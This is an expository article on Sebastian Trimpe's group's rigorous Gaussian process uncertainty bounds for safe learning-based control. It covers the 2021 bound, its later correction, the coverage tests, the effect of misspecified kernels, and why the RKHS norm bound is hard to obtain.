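# Sebastian Trimpe's work on rigorous Gaussian process uncertainty bounds for safe learning

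## Why learning-based control needs certified error bounds

In learning-based control, some of the model behind a controller comes from measured data. An engineer who wants a robot arm to follow a path usually starts from equations of motion, which always leave something out, such as the friction in a joint. A learning method can use measurements to estimate what is missing, but never exactly, so the engineer allows a margin for error and designs a controller that works for anything inside the margin. If the margin is too small, the real machine may lie outside it. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) warn that this can lead to a damaged plant, a crashed robot or, with a medical device, a harmed patient.

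*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), by Christian Fiedler, Carsten Scherer and Sebastian Trimpe, provides an error bound that engineers can compute from the data they have. Trimpe leads the Institute for Data Science in Mechanical Engineering at RWTH Aachen University, where Fiedler has worked on the theory of such bounds. Scherer is a mathematician and control theorist at the University of Stuttgart.

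### Gaussian process regression

The learning method in question is Gaussian process (GP) regression. Let f be an unknown function, say the friction force at each speed, and suppose an engineer has measured it at N inputs. Each measurement yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ contains some noise εᵢ. The method needs a kernel k(x, x′), also called the covariance function, which is a formula for how strongly the values of f at two inputs are related. Kernel and data together give a prediction and a spread at every input x:

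μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **k**(x)

Here **y** is the column of measurements, **K** is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, **k**(x) is the column of kernel values between x and those inputs, and **I** is the identity matrix. The user sets the nominal noise variance λ, which need not equal the true noise variance. The prediction μ(x) is called the posterior mean, and σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation.

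With a single measurement y₁, k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.25, the prediction at the measured input is y₁/1.25, or 0.8 times the measurement, and σ² is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, so σ is about 0.45. Far from that input, where the kernel is close to zero, the prediction approaches 0 and σ approaches 1. σ depends on where the measurement was taken but not on its value.

A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2l²)). The length-scale l sets the distance over which function values stay related. With l = 0.2, the kernel is 0.61 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.6. Matérn kernels, the other common family, have another parameter that allows for rougher functions.

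### The functions that a kernel generates

Every kernel generates a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), with any centres zᵢ and weights αᵢ. The others are limits of such sums. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For a sum of bumps, ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). For example, one squared exponential bump of height 2 has norm 2.

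The norm limits how abruptly a function can change. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, note an inequality which can be written as |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)). For the squared exponential kernel with l = 0.2, a function of norm 2 can change by at most about 0.2 over a step of 0.02. A function that changes by 1 over the same step has a norm of at least 10. The theorems below require a bound B with ‖f‖ ≤ B, which the user has to supply.

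They also need a condition on the noise. Noise ε is R-subgaussian if the expected value of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise meets this condition if it is normal with standard deviation R or always stays between −R and R. Chowdhury and Gopalan require the condition to hold given everything measured so far, so the engineer can use earlier results to choose the next input.

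### Why the posterior spread is no guarantee

The 95 percent usually attached to the band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) is a Bayesian probability. GP regression treats the unknown function f as a random draw from a prior distribution over functions, and the 95 percent is an average over such draws. But the friction in a particular joint is one fixed function, and chance enters only through the measurement noise. A band that contains a fixed, unknown function with a stated probability over the noise is a frequentist bound, and the posterior spread alone does not provide one.

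The example with one measurement shows the gap. Suppose the true value at the measured input is 3 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, which matches λ = 0.25. The prediction is 0.8 times the measurement, so it averages 2.4, which is 0.6 too low. The band extends two posterior standard deviations, or 0.89, on either side of the prediction. Over many repetitions of the measurement, it contains the true value about 77 percent of the time. If the true value is 5, it does so only about 40 percent of the time. Such values are rare under the prior, so they hardly affect the Bayesian average, but someone whose machine has one of them gets a band that misses the true value far more often than that average suggests.

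A more basic mismatch is that a function drawn from a GP with one of the usual kernels has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, as Srinivas, Krause and colleagues point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). These kernels have an infinite-dimensional RKHS, and the draws are rougher than any of its members. The prior thus gives probability zero to the set of functions that a norm bound describes. Fiedler and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that σ(x) measures uncertainty at one input at a time, whereas a safety argument has to hold at all inputs and after every new measurement.

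What control needs is a computable function ν with

P[ |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ν(x) for all x ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small failure probability that the user chooses, such as 0.01. The words "for all x" sit inside the probability. A controller takes a machine through states that nobody can list in advance, and a band that holds with 99 percent probability at each separate input may still fail somewhere far more than 1 percent of the time. All the common bounds have the form ν(x) = βσ(x), so the whole problem comes down to the scaling factor β.

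### What robust control does with the band

Robust control methods take a set of possible systems, the uncertainty set, and look for one controller that works for every system in it. "Works" may mean that the machine settles instead of oscillating, or that it stays within its limits. If the true function lies in the set, the controller is certain to work for it. The true function lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, so the controller works with at least that probability, and the control theory doesn't need to change.

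A companion paper by the same three authors, *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021), works this out for a machine with one unknown component, whose output depends only on its present input and is zero at zero input. Existing design methods can handle such a component if its graph lies between two straight lines through the origin. Fiedler and his co-authors run GP regression on measurements of the component, compute the uncertainty band, and find the smallest and largest slopes of lines from the origin to points in the band. The true slopes lie between these two with probability at least 1 − δ, and a standard method then uses the two slopes to design the controller.

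The width of the band matters as much as its validity, since an infinitely wide band would be valid but useless. If the prediction at input 2 is 1, a half-width of 0.2 gives slopes there from 0.4 to 0.6. A half-width of 2 gives slopes from −0.5 to 1.5, so the controller has to handle a component that could either push the machine or brake it. Performance gets worse as the set grows, and beyond some size no controller achieves the goal for every member.

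The same tension appears when engineers tune a finished controller by trying out settings. As Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) explain in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, each trial runs the real plant, so the search may only try safe settings, but in general nobody knows beforehand which ones are safe. Safe Bayesian optimization therefore tries only settings where the lower edge of the band, μ(x) − βσ(x), stays above a safety threshold. If β is too small, the search can try dangerous settings, and if it is too large, the search cannot move beyond the settings already known to be safe.

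### The bounds of 2010 and 2017

Valid values of β did exist before 2021. They came from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option, sees a noisy reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The first is due to Srinivas and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2010. For noise that never exceeds a known limit, their half-width at round t is

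√(2‖f‖² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)) · σ(x).

Chowdhury and Gopalan improved on it in 2017. They allow any R-subgaussian noise, and their half-width is

(B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) · σ(x).

The first term covers the systematic error, such as the shortfall of 0.6 in the example above, which never exceeds ‖f‖σ(x). The second term covers the error that noise adds.

Both formulas contain the maximum information gain γₜ, which is the most that t measurements can reveal about f when their inputs are chosen as well as possible. For t inputs with kernel matrix **K** and noise variance λ, the information gained about f is ½ ln det(**I** + **K**/λ), and γₜ is the largest value of this quantity over all sets of t inputs.

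γₜ is difficult to use in a safety margin because computing it requires finding the most informative set of inputs, an NP-hard problem with no known efficient solution. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring next where σ is largest yields a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the maximum information, so dividing that set's information by 0.63 gives a valid upper limit on γₜ. They call this procedure laborious and prefer formulas for the growth of γₜ, which is of order (ln t)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel with d input dimensions. But these formulas leave the constant factor unspecified, so an engineer with fifty measurements cannot use them to determine whether γₜ is 8 or 15. For a kernel tailored to a particular machine, there may be no such formula at all.

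With B = 2, R = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and t = 50, and with γ set to 8 in both formulas for comparison, the 2010 bound puts the edge of the band about 1,200 posterior standard deviations from the prediction, which is too wide to exclude anything of interest. The 2017 bound gives a moderate 4.6. This suggests that the constants are the main problem with the older bound and γ is the main problem with the newer one. γ is a worst case over all placements of the measurements, but a real search clusters them around promising settings and gains less information, so the band is wider than the collected data require. Replacing γ with an upper limit widens it further. The 2017 theorem also sets λ slightly above 1. With a precise sensor, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, this leaves σ at about 0.7 at a single measured input (again with k(x, x) = 1), whereas λ = 0.0001 would give 0.01.

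In the 2021 paper on the bounds, Fiedler and colleagues consider both results very conservative, especially for control. According to the 2024 paper, such conservative bounds can stop a safe search from exploring at all.

### Fixing β by hand

So practitioners chose β by heuristic. Fiedler and colleagues list published methods that hold β constant at 2, 3 or 4, and every earlier implementation they know of SafeOpt, the best-known safe optimization algorithm, used some heuristic. The practice goes back to the bandit papers. Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm did better with β cut to a fifth of its theoretical value, though this β came from a different theorem, for functions drawn from the prior. In a test on temperature sensors, Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1, a value they had found by cross-validation. In a bandit problem, a poorly chosen value means some lost reward.

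Trimpe's own group did the same in a hardware experiment. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, extended SafeOpt to search for better controllers outside the region first known to be safe, with a backup controller that can take over. Their safety theorem requires a scaling factor of B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). For the experiment, on a pole balanced on a rotating arm, they set β to 3 without giving values of B, γ or δ that would produce it. (The paper writes the half-width as √β · σ(x), so taken literally the band extended only 1.7 standard deviations on each side.) The pole never fell, while a competing method that tolerates failures had 10 failures in one run and 7 in another. This is decent evidence that the method worked on that pendulum, but not evidence for the theorem, because the experiment did not meet the theorem's condition.

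Engineers normally validate a rule of thumb through trial and error, but β is supposed to prevent the errors, so a user who tries out values of β on the real machine is already running the risk. A constant β also stays the same as data accumulate, although γ grows, and no one can say which failure probability a value of 3 corresponds to. In the theorems, β depends on the complexity of the function, the size of the noise and the accepted risk. Once a fixed number replaces these, the proofs no longer apply, and neither do the guarantees of stability or safety that rest on them. The group later measured how often uncertainty bands with such a fixed β fail. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues used the fact that a control engineer usually designs the controller after the measurements are in, so β can depend on the inputs that were actually measured instead of the worst case over all possible inputs.

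## The 2021 bound, its correction and its tests

An analysis of a bandit algorithm has to predict its performance in advance, so it must cover every set of inputs that the algorithm might choose. This is why the bounds of 2010 and 2017 contain the maximum information gain γ. A control engineer who already has the measurements knows the kernel matrix **K** and can compute how much information those measurements carry. Fiedler and colleagues therefore used Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof without its last step, which replaces this number with the worst case, γ.

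The drawback is that the engineer cannot predict the width of the band before the experiment. This would matter in a bandit problem, but it rarely matters to someone who already has the data.

### Theorem 1

In its corrected form, the scaling factor after N measurements is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( log det( (λ̄/λ)**K** + λ̄**I** ) − 2 log δ ), with λ̄ = max(1, λ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within βσ(x) of the prediction μ(x) at every input x and after every number of measurements. The engineer can therefore stop measuring at any time. The theorem needs a positive definite kernel, a valid norm bound B and R-subgaussian noise, and it allows any λ above zero.

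For λ up to 1, the log-determinant is exactly twice the information gained from the measurements. The formula then differs from the 2017 one in using the actual information gain instead of the worst case, and in having a factor 1/√λ that allows for small λ. The determinant takes almost no extra computation, because GP regression usually factorizes the matrix **K** + λ**I** anyway. Since γ no longer appears, the formula also works for kernels tailored to a particular machine.

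### How the proof works

Let **f** be the column of true values at the measured inputs and **ε** the column of noise values, so that **y** = **f** + **ε**. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements with weights **w** = (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**k**(x). Its error therefore splits into two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − **w**ᵀ**f** ] − **w**ᵀ**ε**.

The bracket is the error that would remain with a perfect sensor. In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel bump centred at x, so the bracket is the inner product of f with the difference between that bump and a weighted sum of the bumps at the measured inputs. The squared norm of this difference is σ²(x) − λ‖**w**‖², which is at most σ²(x). The bracket is therefore at most ‖f‖σ(x) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is at most Bσ(x).

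For the noise part, the same inequality gives

|**w**ᵀ**ε**| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · √( **ε**ᵀ**K**(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**ε** ).

On the right-hand side, x appears only in σ(x). The randomness is all in a single number that is the same for every input, so a limit on that number covers the whole input space at once.

An ordinary tail bound for that number would treat **K** as fixed. But if the engineer chose later inputs after seeing earlier results, **K** depends on the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan had proved an inequality for this situation, called self-normalized because it measures the noise against a matrix built from the same inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all N,

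**ε**ᵀ**K**(**K** + η**I**)⁻¹**ε** ≤ R² ( log det(**K** + η**I**) − 2 log δ ),

provided η is at least 1. For λ ≥ 1 one can set η = λ. For smaller λ, the corrected proof rescales the kernel: **K**(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹ is the same matrix as (**K**/λ)(**K**/λ + **I**)⁻¹, so the inequality applies to **K**/λ with η = 1. Adding the two parts of the error gives the theorem.

### One measurement

Suppose an engineer has a single measurement y = 1, with k(x, x) = 1, B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. At the measured input, the prediction is 1/1.01 = 0.99 and σ is 0.0995. The determinant is 1/0.01 + 1 = 101, so the root is √(4.62 + 9.21) = 3.72. Since R/√λ = 1, β is 2 + 3.72 = 5.72. The half-width βσ is therefore 0.57, and the band runs from 0.42 to 1.56. About 0.20 of the half-width covers the systematic error and 0.37 covers the noise.

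A large β can still give a narrow band, because σ also depends on λ. Setting λ = 1 in the example lowers β to 2.31 but raises σ to 0.71, and the half-width grows to 1.64. With λ = 0.0001, β is 45 but the half-width is only 0.45. The theorem holds for each of these choices if the engineer fixes λ beforehand. Fiedler and colleagues leave open which is best.

### The error in the first version

The version that Fiedler and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2021 had a simpler formula:

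β = B + R · √( log det(**K** + λ̄**I**) − 2 log δ ).

The original bound lacks the factor 1/√λ in front of the root and the factor λ̄/λ in the determinant. The error is in the proof, in the supplement to the original paper. To meet the condition η ≥ 1, the authors replaced λ with λ̄ in **ε**ᵀ**K**(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**ε**. This makes the expression smaller, although they asserted that the replacement could only increase it. With one measurement and k(x, x) = 1, the factor between **ε**ᵀ and **ε** drops from 0.99 to 0.5 when λ = 0.01 is replaced with λ̄ = 1. The factor 1/√λ, present one line earlier, then disappears. In their note on the corrections, the authors attribute the problem to an incorrect use of λ̄.

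The old formula is still valid for λ ≥ 1. In that range λ̄ equals λ, so the replacement changes nothing, and leaving out 1/√λ only makes the band wider than necessary. For λ < 1, the old β does not depend on λ. It stays at the correct value for λ = 1, but the first version in effect combined it with the smaller σ that results from a smaller λ.

In the example with one measurement, the old formula gives β = 2.31 and a half-width of 0.23 instead of 0.57. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the true value at the measured input falls outside this band about 2 percent of the time, more than the 1 percent that δ allows. For a simpler function with B = 0.5, it would fall outside the old band about 41 percent of the time. So the original theorem was false as well as unproved for λ below 1. The problem is worst for precise sensors, because engineers naturally choose a small λ for them.

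The paper's second bound, Proposition 2, did not need correcting. It covers inputs fixed in advance and independent noise, and its half-width is

Bσ(x) + R · ‖(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**k**(x)‖ · √( N + 2√(N log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

The proof treats the systematic error as before. It bounds the noise term by the length of the weight vector times a standard limit on the length of **ε**. This avoids the determinant and allows λ = 0, but the result holds only for a single N fixed in advance, so it does not apply if an engineer keeps measuring until the band looks narrow enough. In the example, the band's half-width is 0.58, almost the same as with Theorem 1.

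### Coverage tests

Fiedler and colleagues tested Theorem 1 on artificial functions, whose true values they knew. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1, each with RKHS norm 2, by summing between 5 and 200 kernel bumps with random centres and weights. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 samples, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They ran GP regression with the same kernel and λ = 0.5, computed the band with B = 2 and R = 0.5, and counted a failure if the function left the band at any of 1,000 grid points. They knew of no earlier test of this kind, and previous authors had mostly tested only the finished algorithms.

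The bound did not fail in any of the 500,000 data sets for the squared exponential kernel or in another 500,000 for a Matérn kernel, even at δ = 0.1, where the theorem allows failures in a tenth of the data sets. The bound is therefore conservative for these functions. But the original paper had reported the same result with the faulty formula. The tests did not reveal the error in the theorem because neither these functions nor this noise level came close to the worst case.

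The correction did change the average values of β:

| Kernel and version | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, original | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Squared exponential, corrected | 6.95 | 7.39 | 7.80 | 8.19 |
| Matérn, original | 4.33 | 4.57 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| Matérn, corrected | 7.36 | 7.78 | 8.16 | 8.53 |

The corrected β values do not quite match the stated settings. They grow with falling δ as if R/√λ were 1, but R = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 give 0.71. With 0.71, β at δ = 0.01 would be about 5.8 instead of 7.39. The test may have used λ = 0.25, the true noise variance, or the table may overstate β.

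Both versions of the paper describe the scaling factors as roughly in the range of the heuristics in the literature. That was fair for a factor of 4.45, since practitioners commonly used 2, 3 or 4, but it is not fair for 7.39 or even 5.8. In 2025, Fiedler and colleagues still wrote that the resulting uncertainty sets were "only slightly larger than common heuristics", and in the same text they gave β = 2 as the usual heuristic. The corrected factor of 7.39 makes the band 3.7 times as wide as β = 2 does.

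The loss is smaller than it appears from the table. Setting λ = 1, where the old formula is correct, restores the old β of 4.45. Compared with λ = 0.5, this increases σ by at most a factor of √2, so the valid band is at most 41 percent wider than the one in the original paper.

### Smaller factors and kinder test functions

The group also tested how small β could be before the band failed. At δ = 0.01, they replaced the theorem's value with 20 evenly spaced values, starting at 2. For the Matérn functions, even β = 2 produced no failures. For the squared exponential kernel, values near 2 failed much more often than 1 percent of the time on the worst of the 50 functions. So the most common heuristic can fail even when the kernel is correct and the noise is well behaved, while the theorem's value is conservative.

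The failure rate depended on how the test functions were made. Besides the sums of bumps, Fiedler and colleagues built functions for the squared exponential kernel from an orthonormal basis of its RKHS, a set of building blocks for every function in that space. They combined between 5 and 50 of these with random weights and scaled the result to norm 2. These functions have the same norm as the sums of bumps but seem to turn more sharply, and small values of β failed on them more often. In a separate test with a deliberately wrong length-scale, excess failures appeared only with the functions built from the basis.

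A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function within the norm bound, including unusual ones that a random generator rarely produces. Finding no violations in tests on sums of bumps is therefore weak evidence that a smaller β is safe. It also does not prove that the theorem's bound is looser than necessary, since the bound may be nearly tight for some functions.

### Two control examples

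To show that the band is narrow enough to be useful, the 2021 paper applies it to robust model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The robust version plans with tightened limits, so that even the worst disturbance cannot push the system past the real limits. The larger the possible disturbances, the tighter the limits must be and the fewer plans the controller can choose from.

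The system is a simulated mass on a spring with a damper and an unknown friction-like force that depends on velocity. Position and velocity must stay between −10 and 10, and the control input between −3 and 3. Before any learning, the force is known only to lie between −7 and 7. Fiedler and colleagues sampled it at 100 random velocities, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and computed the band for δ = 0.001. The tightened limits left the planner much more room with this band than with the original range. The existing control method's guarantees that the system stays within its limits and settles near the target carry over with probability at least 99.9 percent.

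The correction matters most when the noise is this small. If B is 2 and λ equals the noise variance, the old formula gives a β of about 2.1, while a rough calculation with the corrected one gives about 20. With so many precise samples, σ is mostly below 0.01, so the band should still be narrow compared with a range of ±7, and the conclusion probably stands. The example also favors the method because it replaces the realistic friction curve of an earlier study with a random function from a known RKHS with known norm. The controller was not tested on hardware.

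The companion paper on controller synthesis shows the gain more clearly. Fiedler and colleagues took a standard model of a distillation column and put the same unknown component into both channels. They first assumed that the component's slopes lay between −0.9 and 0.9. The best controller they found for this range had a guaranteed performance level of 10.56, where lower is better. Using 50 noisy samples and δ = 0.001, they narrowed the range to between −0.25 and 0.55, and the level fell to 3.16. The true slopes lay between −0.06 and 0.36. In repeated trials with 100 to 300 samples, the range narrowed further and the performance improved further.

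The paper dates from May 2021, and its β has the factor 2R in front of the root where the corrected theorem has R/√λ. With the noise variance and λ both equal to 0.05, 2R is 0.45 and R/√λ is 1. The corrected theorem therefore does not support the stated 99.9 percent with this constant. A valid band would be wider and the level of 3.16 somewhat worse, but probably not drastically, because B alone (set to twice the true norm) already contributes 5.2 to β.

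### Earlier and later rivals

Fiedler and his co-authors never claimed that the idea behind Theorem 1 was new. The 2021 paper notes that data-dependent bounds of this sort seemed to be well known among bandit researchers, and that apparently nobody in control had tried them with GP regression. Three years later, Fiedler and colleagues traced a better bound to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012. It follows from combining two of the thesis's results:

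β = B + (R/√λ) · √( log det(**I** + **K**/λ) − 2 log δ ).

(The 2024 preprint prints an equivalent formula without a square root that the determinant needs. The line after it requires the root, and so does the published version, which states that the two bounds coincide for λ below 1.)

For λ up to 1, the corrected Theorem 1 is identical to a 2012 result. For larger λ the older bound is tighter, because Theorem 1 has an extra N log λ under the root. The 2024 paper calls the difference negligible in practice, which is true for λ just above 1 but not for λ = 2 with 50 samples. The extra term is then about 35, while everything else under the root would come to less than 24 in the group's own coverage tests at δ = 0.01. The older formula is just as easy to compute, so an engineer has no reason to prefer Theorem 1 there. The 2021 paper's contribution was to bring such a bound into control and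 to test how often it fails.

Stronger assumptions about the noise can narrow the band. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (European Control Conference, 2025) presents a bound for normally distributed measurement noise and proves that, under mild conditions, it is tighter than previously documented bounds. Theorem 1 does not require normal noise, so an engineer who knows only a limit on the size of the sensor error can still use it.

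## What the guarantee assumes about the unknown function

Theorem 1 also requires the engineer to know a kernel whose RKHS contains f and an upper bound B on the norm of f in that RKHS. Finitely many measurements cannot confirm either assumption.

### Choosing the kernel

To model a friction curve, engineers have to choose a kernel. They usually pick a family, such as the squared exponential kernels, and fit the length-scale to the measurements. Theorem 1 does not cover this procedure because it assumes the kernel is fixed before the data arrive. In the 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues say that how to include the fitting step is an important open question.

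Researchers disagree about how restrictive it is to assume that f lies in the RKHS. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider it generally unrestrictive, because the RKHS of many kernels contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But if f lies outside the RKHS, the norms of these approximations grow without limit as they get closer to f, so no single B bounds them all. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues called the assumption "much more stringent and delicate" than the existence of good approximations. A year later, Fiedler and colleagues described it as harmless in most cases. The group's own tests with wrong length-scales support the 2024 view.

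### A length-scale that is too short

The engineer may use a kernel k when the norm bound B refers to a different kernel k̃. Proposition 3 of the 2021 paper shows that Theorem 1 applies unchanged if every function in the RKHS of k̃ also belongs to the RKHS of k and has no larger norm there, because B is then valid for k too. From this, Fiedler and colleagues derive Proposition 4, which states that with squared exponential kernels, Theorem 1 still holds if the chosen length-scale l is shorter than the true one, l̃. Intuitively, a shorter length-scale allows more complex functions, so it should allow the simpler ones as well.

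The RKHS for the shorter length-scale contains these functions but can give them larger norms. For example, a bump of height 2 with length-scale 0.5 has norm 2 under its own kernel but about 2.7 under the kernel with length-scale 0.2. Proposition 3 applies only if k − k̃ is positive semidefinite, meaning that no matrix of its values has a negative eigenvalue. Both kernels equal 1 when the two inputs coincide, so for two different inputs the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and some number c off it. Its eigenvalues are c and −c, and one of them is negative unless c is zero, so the condition fails whenever the kernels differ.

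This gap in the proof makes Proposition 4 false in three dimensions. A counterexample uses six almost noise-free measurements around an input x, one on each side along each axis, all at a distance where the chosen kernel has the value 0.8. The unknown function f is a bump of height B centred at x, with a length-scale ten times the chosen one. f is nearly constant across these points, but the prediction at x is too high by about 0.21B, which exceeds the band's limit of Bσ(x), or 0.18B.

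In their corrected version, Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the norm can grow and add a footnote requiring B to be valid for k̃. They had already assumed this, but the proof works only if B is valid for k.

The engineer can easily correct B by multiplying it by (l̃/l)^(d/2), which makes Proposition 4 true. For kernels of this type, ‖f‖² is, up to a constant, the integral of |f̂(ω)|²/k̂(ω) over all frequencies ω, where the hats denote Fourier transforms. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, k̂(ω) is proportional to l^d · exp(−l²|ω|²/2). Replacing l̃ with a shorter l therefore multiplies the integrand by at most (l̃/l)^d, with the maximum at ω = 0, so the norm grows by at most the square root of that factor. For l̃ = 0.5 and l = 0.2, B must be multiplied by 1.58 in one dimension but by 98 in ten.

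Fiedler and colleagues tested this pair of length-scales in one dimension and found no failures, but they probably used too small a B. They should have multiplied B by 1.58, raising it from 2 to 3.16, which would have made the average β 1.16 higher than with the correct kernel. In the corrected paper, however, the average β for this test is 6.97 at δ = 0.01, which is 0.42 lower than with the correct kernel. Setting B to 1.58, instead of multiplying it by 1.58, would cause this drop. The test still produced no failures, which is consistent with the conservatism seen in the earlier coverage tests.

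A short length-scale has another cost. Each measurement then says less about its surroundings, so the band stays wide between measurements.

### A length-scale that is too long

The opposite mistake is worse. A bump with length-scale 0.2 has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5, so no B is valid for it. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with norm 2 for the shorter length-scale and ran GP regression with the longer one. They then counted the functions that left the band in more than a fraction δ of the 10,000 data sets:

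| δ | Functions failing too often | Average β, original | Average β, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 50 | 3.88 | 6.11 |
| 0.01 | 6 of 50 | 4.16 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 12 of 50 | 4.41 | 7.11 |
| 0.0001 | 13 of 50 | 4.64 | 7.54 |

Both versions of the paper give the same four counts, although the corrected β makes the band about 1.6 times as wide. A wider band should fail less often, and the corrected supplement does not mention a new count, so the four counts probably describe the old band. Nobody has reported how often the corrected band fails. The test still shows that a plausible error in the length-scale can break the guarantee.

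### Allowing for any wrong kernel

Theorem 5 is meant for such cases. It assumes that k and k̃ never differ by more than a known amount ε̃ and that B is valid for k̃. The half-width of the band is then

β̄ · √(σ²(x) + S²(x)) + C(x)‖**y**‖.

The proof starts from the GP regression that the engineer would have run with k̃. Theorem 1 applies to it, but the engineer cannot compute its results, so the proof bounds them using k:

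- β̄ is the scaling factor with a larger determinant, because each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix can be off by up to Nε̃.
- S²(x) limits the error in the posterior variance.
- C(x)‖**y**‖ limits the distance between the two predictions. Both predictions are weighted sums of the measurements, and C(x) bounds the difference between their weights.

With **M** = (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹, the last quantity is

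C(x) = (1/λ + ‖**M**‖)(‖**k**(x)‖ + √N ε̃) + ‖**M**‖ √N ε̃.

(The theorem has a minus sign in one of the inverses where the proof has a plus.)

When the kernel is exactly right, ε̃ is 0 and the two predictions coincide, but C(x) equals (1/λ + ‖**M**‖)‖**k**(x)‖ instead of 0. This happens because the proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms, which stays large even when the matrices are identical. In the earlier example with one measurement and λ = 0.01, Theorem 5 gives a half-width of about 158 even with a perfect kernel, compared with 0.57 from Theorem 1.

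The paper's own test shows the same problem. In the test with too long a length-scale, none of the functions left the band from Theorem 5, but the band was on average 72 to 77 wide. A norm of 2 already confines a function to values between −2 and 2, so a band of width 4 would have been valid without any measurements. Fiedler and colleagues say the widths indicate "some conservatism", which is a considerable understatement. The widths are also puzzling, because Fiedler and colleagues originally reported 95 to 97, and the correction only increases β̄, which should have made the band wider.

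The standard identity **A**⁻¹ − **B**⁻¹ = **A**⁻¹(**B** − **A**)**B**⁻¹ would remove the jump. It bounds the difference between the inverses by Nε̃/λ², which goes to zero as ε̃ does. With the 50 samples and λ = 0.5 used in the tests, however, this bound is tighter than the paper's only when ε̃ is below about 0.02, which corresponds to a length-scale error of roughly 3 percent.

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, certain wrong kernels cause "only graceful degradation". That is fair if the length-scale is only somewhat too short, the input has few dimensions, and the engineer enlarges B. It isn't true of Theorem 5, whose band is useless even when the kernel is right.

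### Why B is hard to find

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues hoped that engineers could derive B, the upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, from knowledge of their field, but left the method for future work. In their supplement's worked example, they set B to 3 by rounding up the true norm of an artificial function, which was 2. Nobody can do this for a real machine, because its true norm is unknown. Three years later, Fiedler and colleagues went through the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound.

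The reason is that the factor 1/k̂(ω) in the Fourier formula grows extremely fast with frequency for a squared exponential kernel. A ripple whose wavelength equals the length-scale contributes roughly 19,000 times as much to the norm as a slow variation of the same amplitude, so a ripple with an amplitude of 0.0001 adds as much as a slow variation with an amplitude of about 2. No engineer could rule out such a ripple in a friction curve. Knowing the maximum slope doesn't help, because the ripple hardly changes it. Matérn kernels penalize high frequencies less, but the engineer would still need to know the whole frequency content of f.

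Measurements provide only a lower bound on the unknown function's norm. Among all functions that pass through a given set of exact values **f**, the smallest norm is √(**f**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**f**), so the true norm is at least this large. Adding points can only raise this bound, and the gap to the true norm remains unknown because f may vary in complicated ways between the points. With noisy data, even the lower bound is unreliable, since a curve through every measurement also follows the noise.

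Choosing a very large B to be safe widens the band, because the half-width contains the term Bσ(x). In the example with one measurement, raising B from 2 to 20 widens the band at the measured input from ±0.57 to ±2.36. An engineer who can measure anywhere can compensate by collecting more data, but a safe search can't, because it gets stuck when the band is too wide. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot tell which values of B are conservative. A B of 20 is cautious if the norm is 2 but too small if the norm is 200, and a user may not know which is the case.

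### Estimating the norm from data

Several researchers have tried to estimate the norm anyway. Tokmak and colleagues do so during a safe search. At each step, their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes their norms and uses one of the largest as B. A neural network can raise this value, but the guarantee does not depend on the network. With confidence 1 − κ, B is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − γ. For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the theorem requires 64 random functions.

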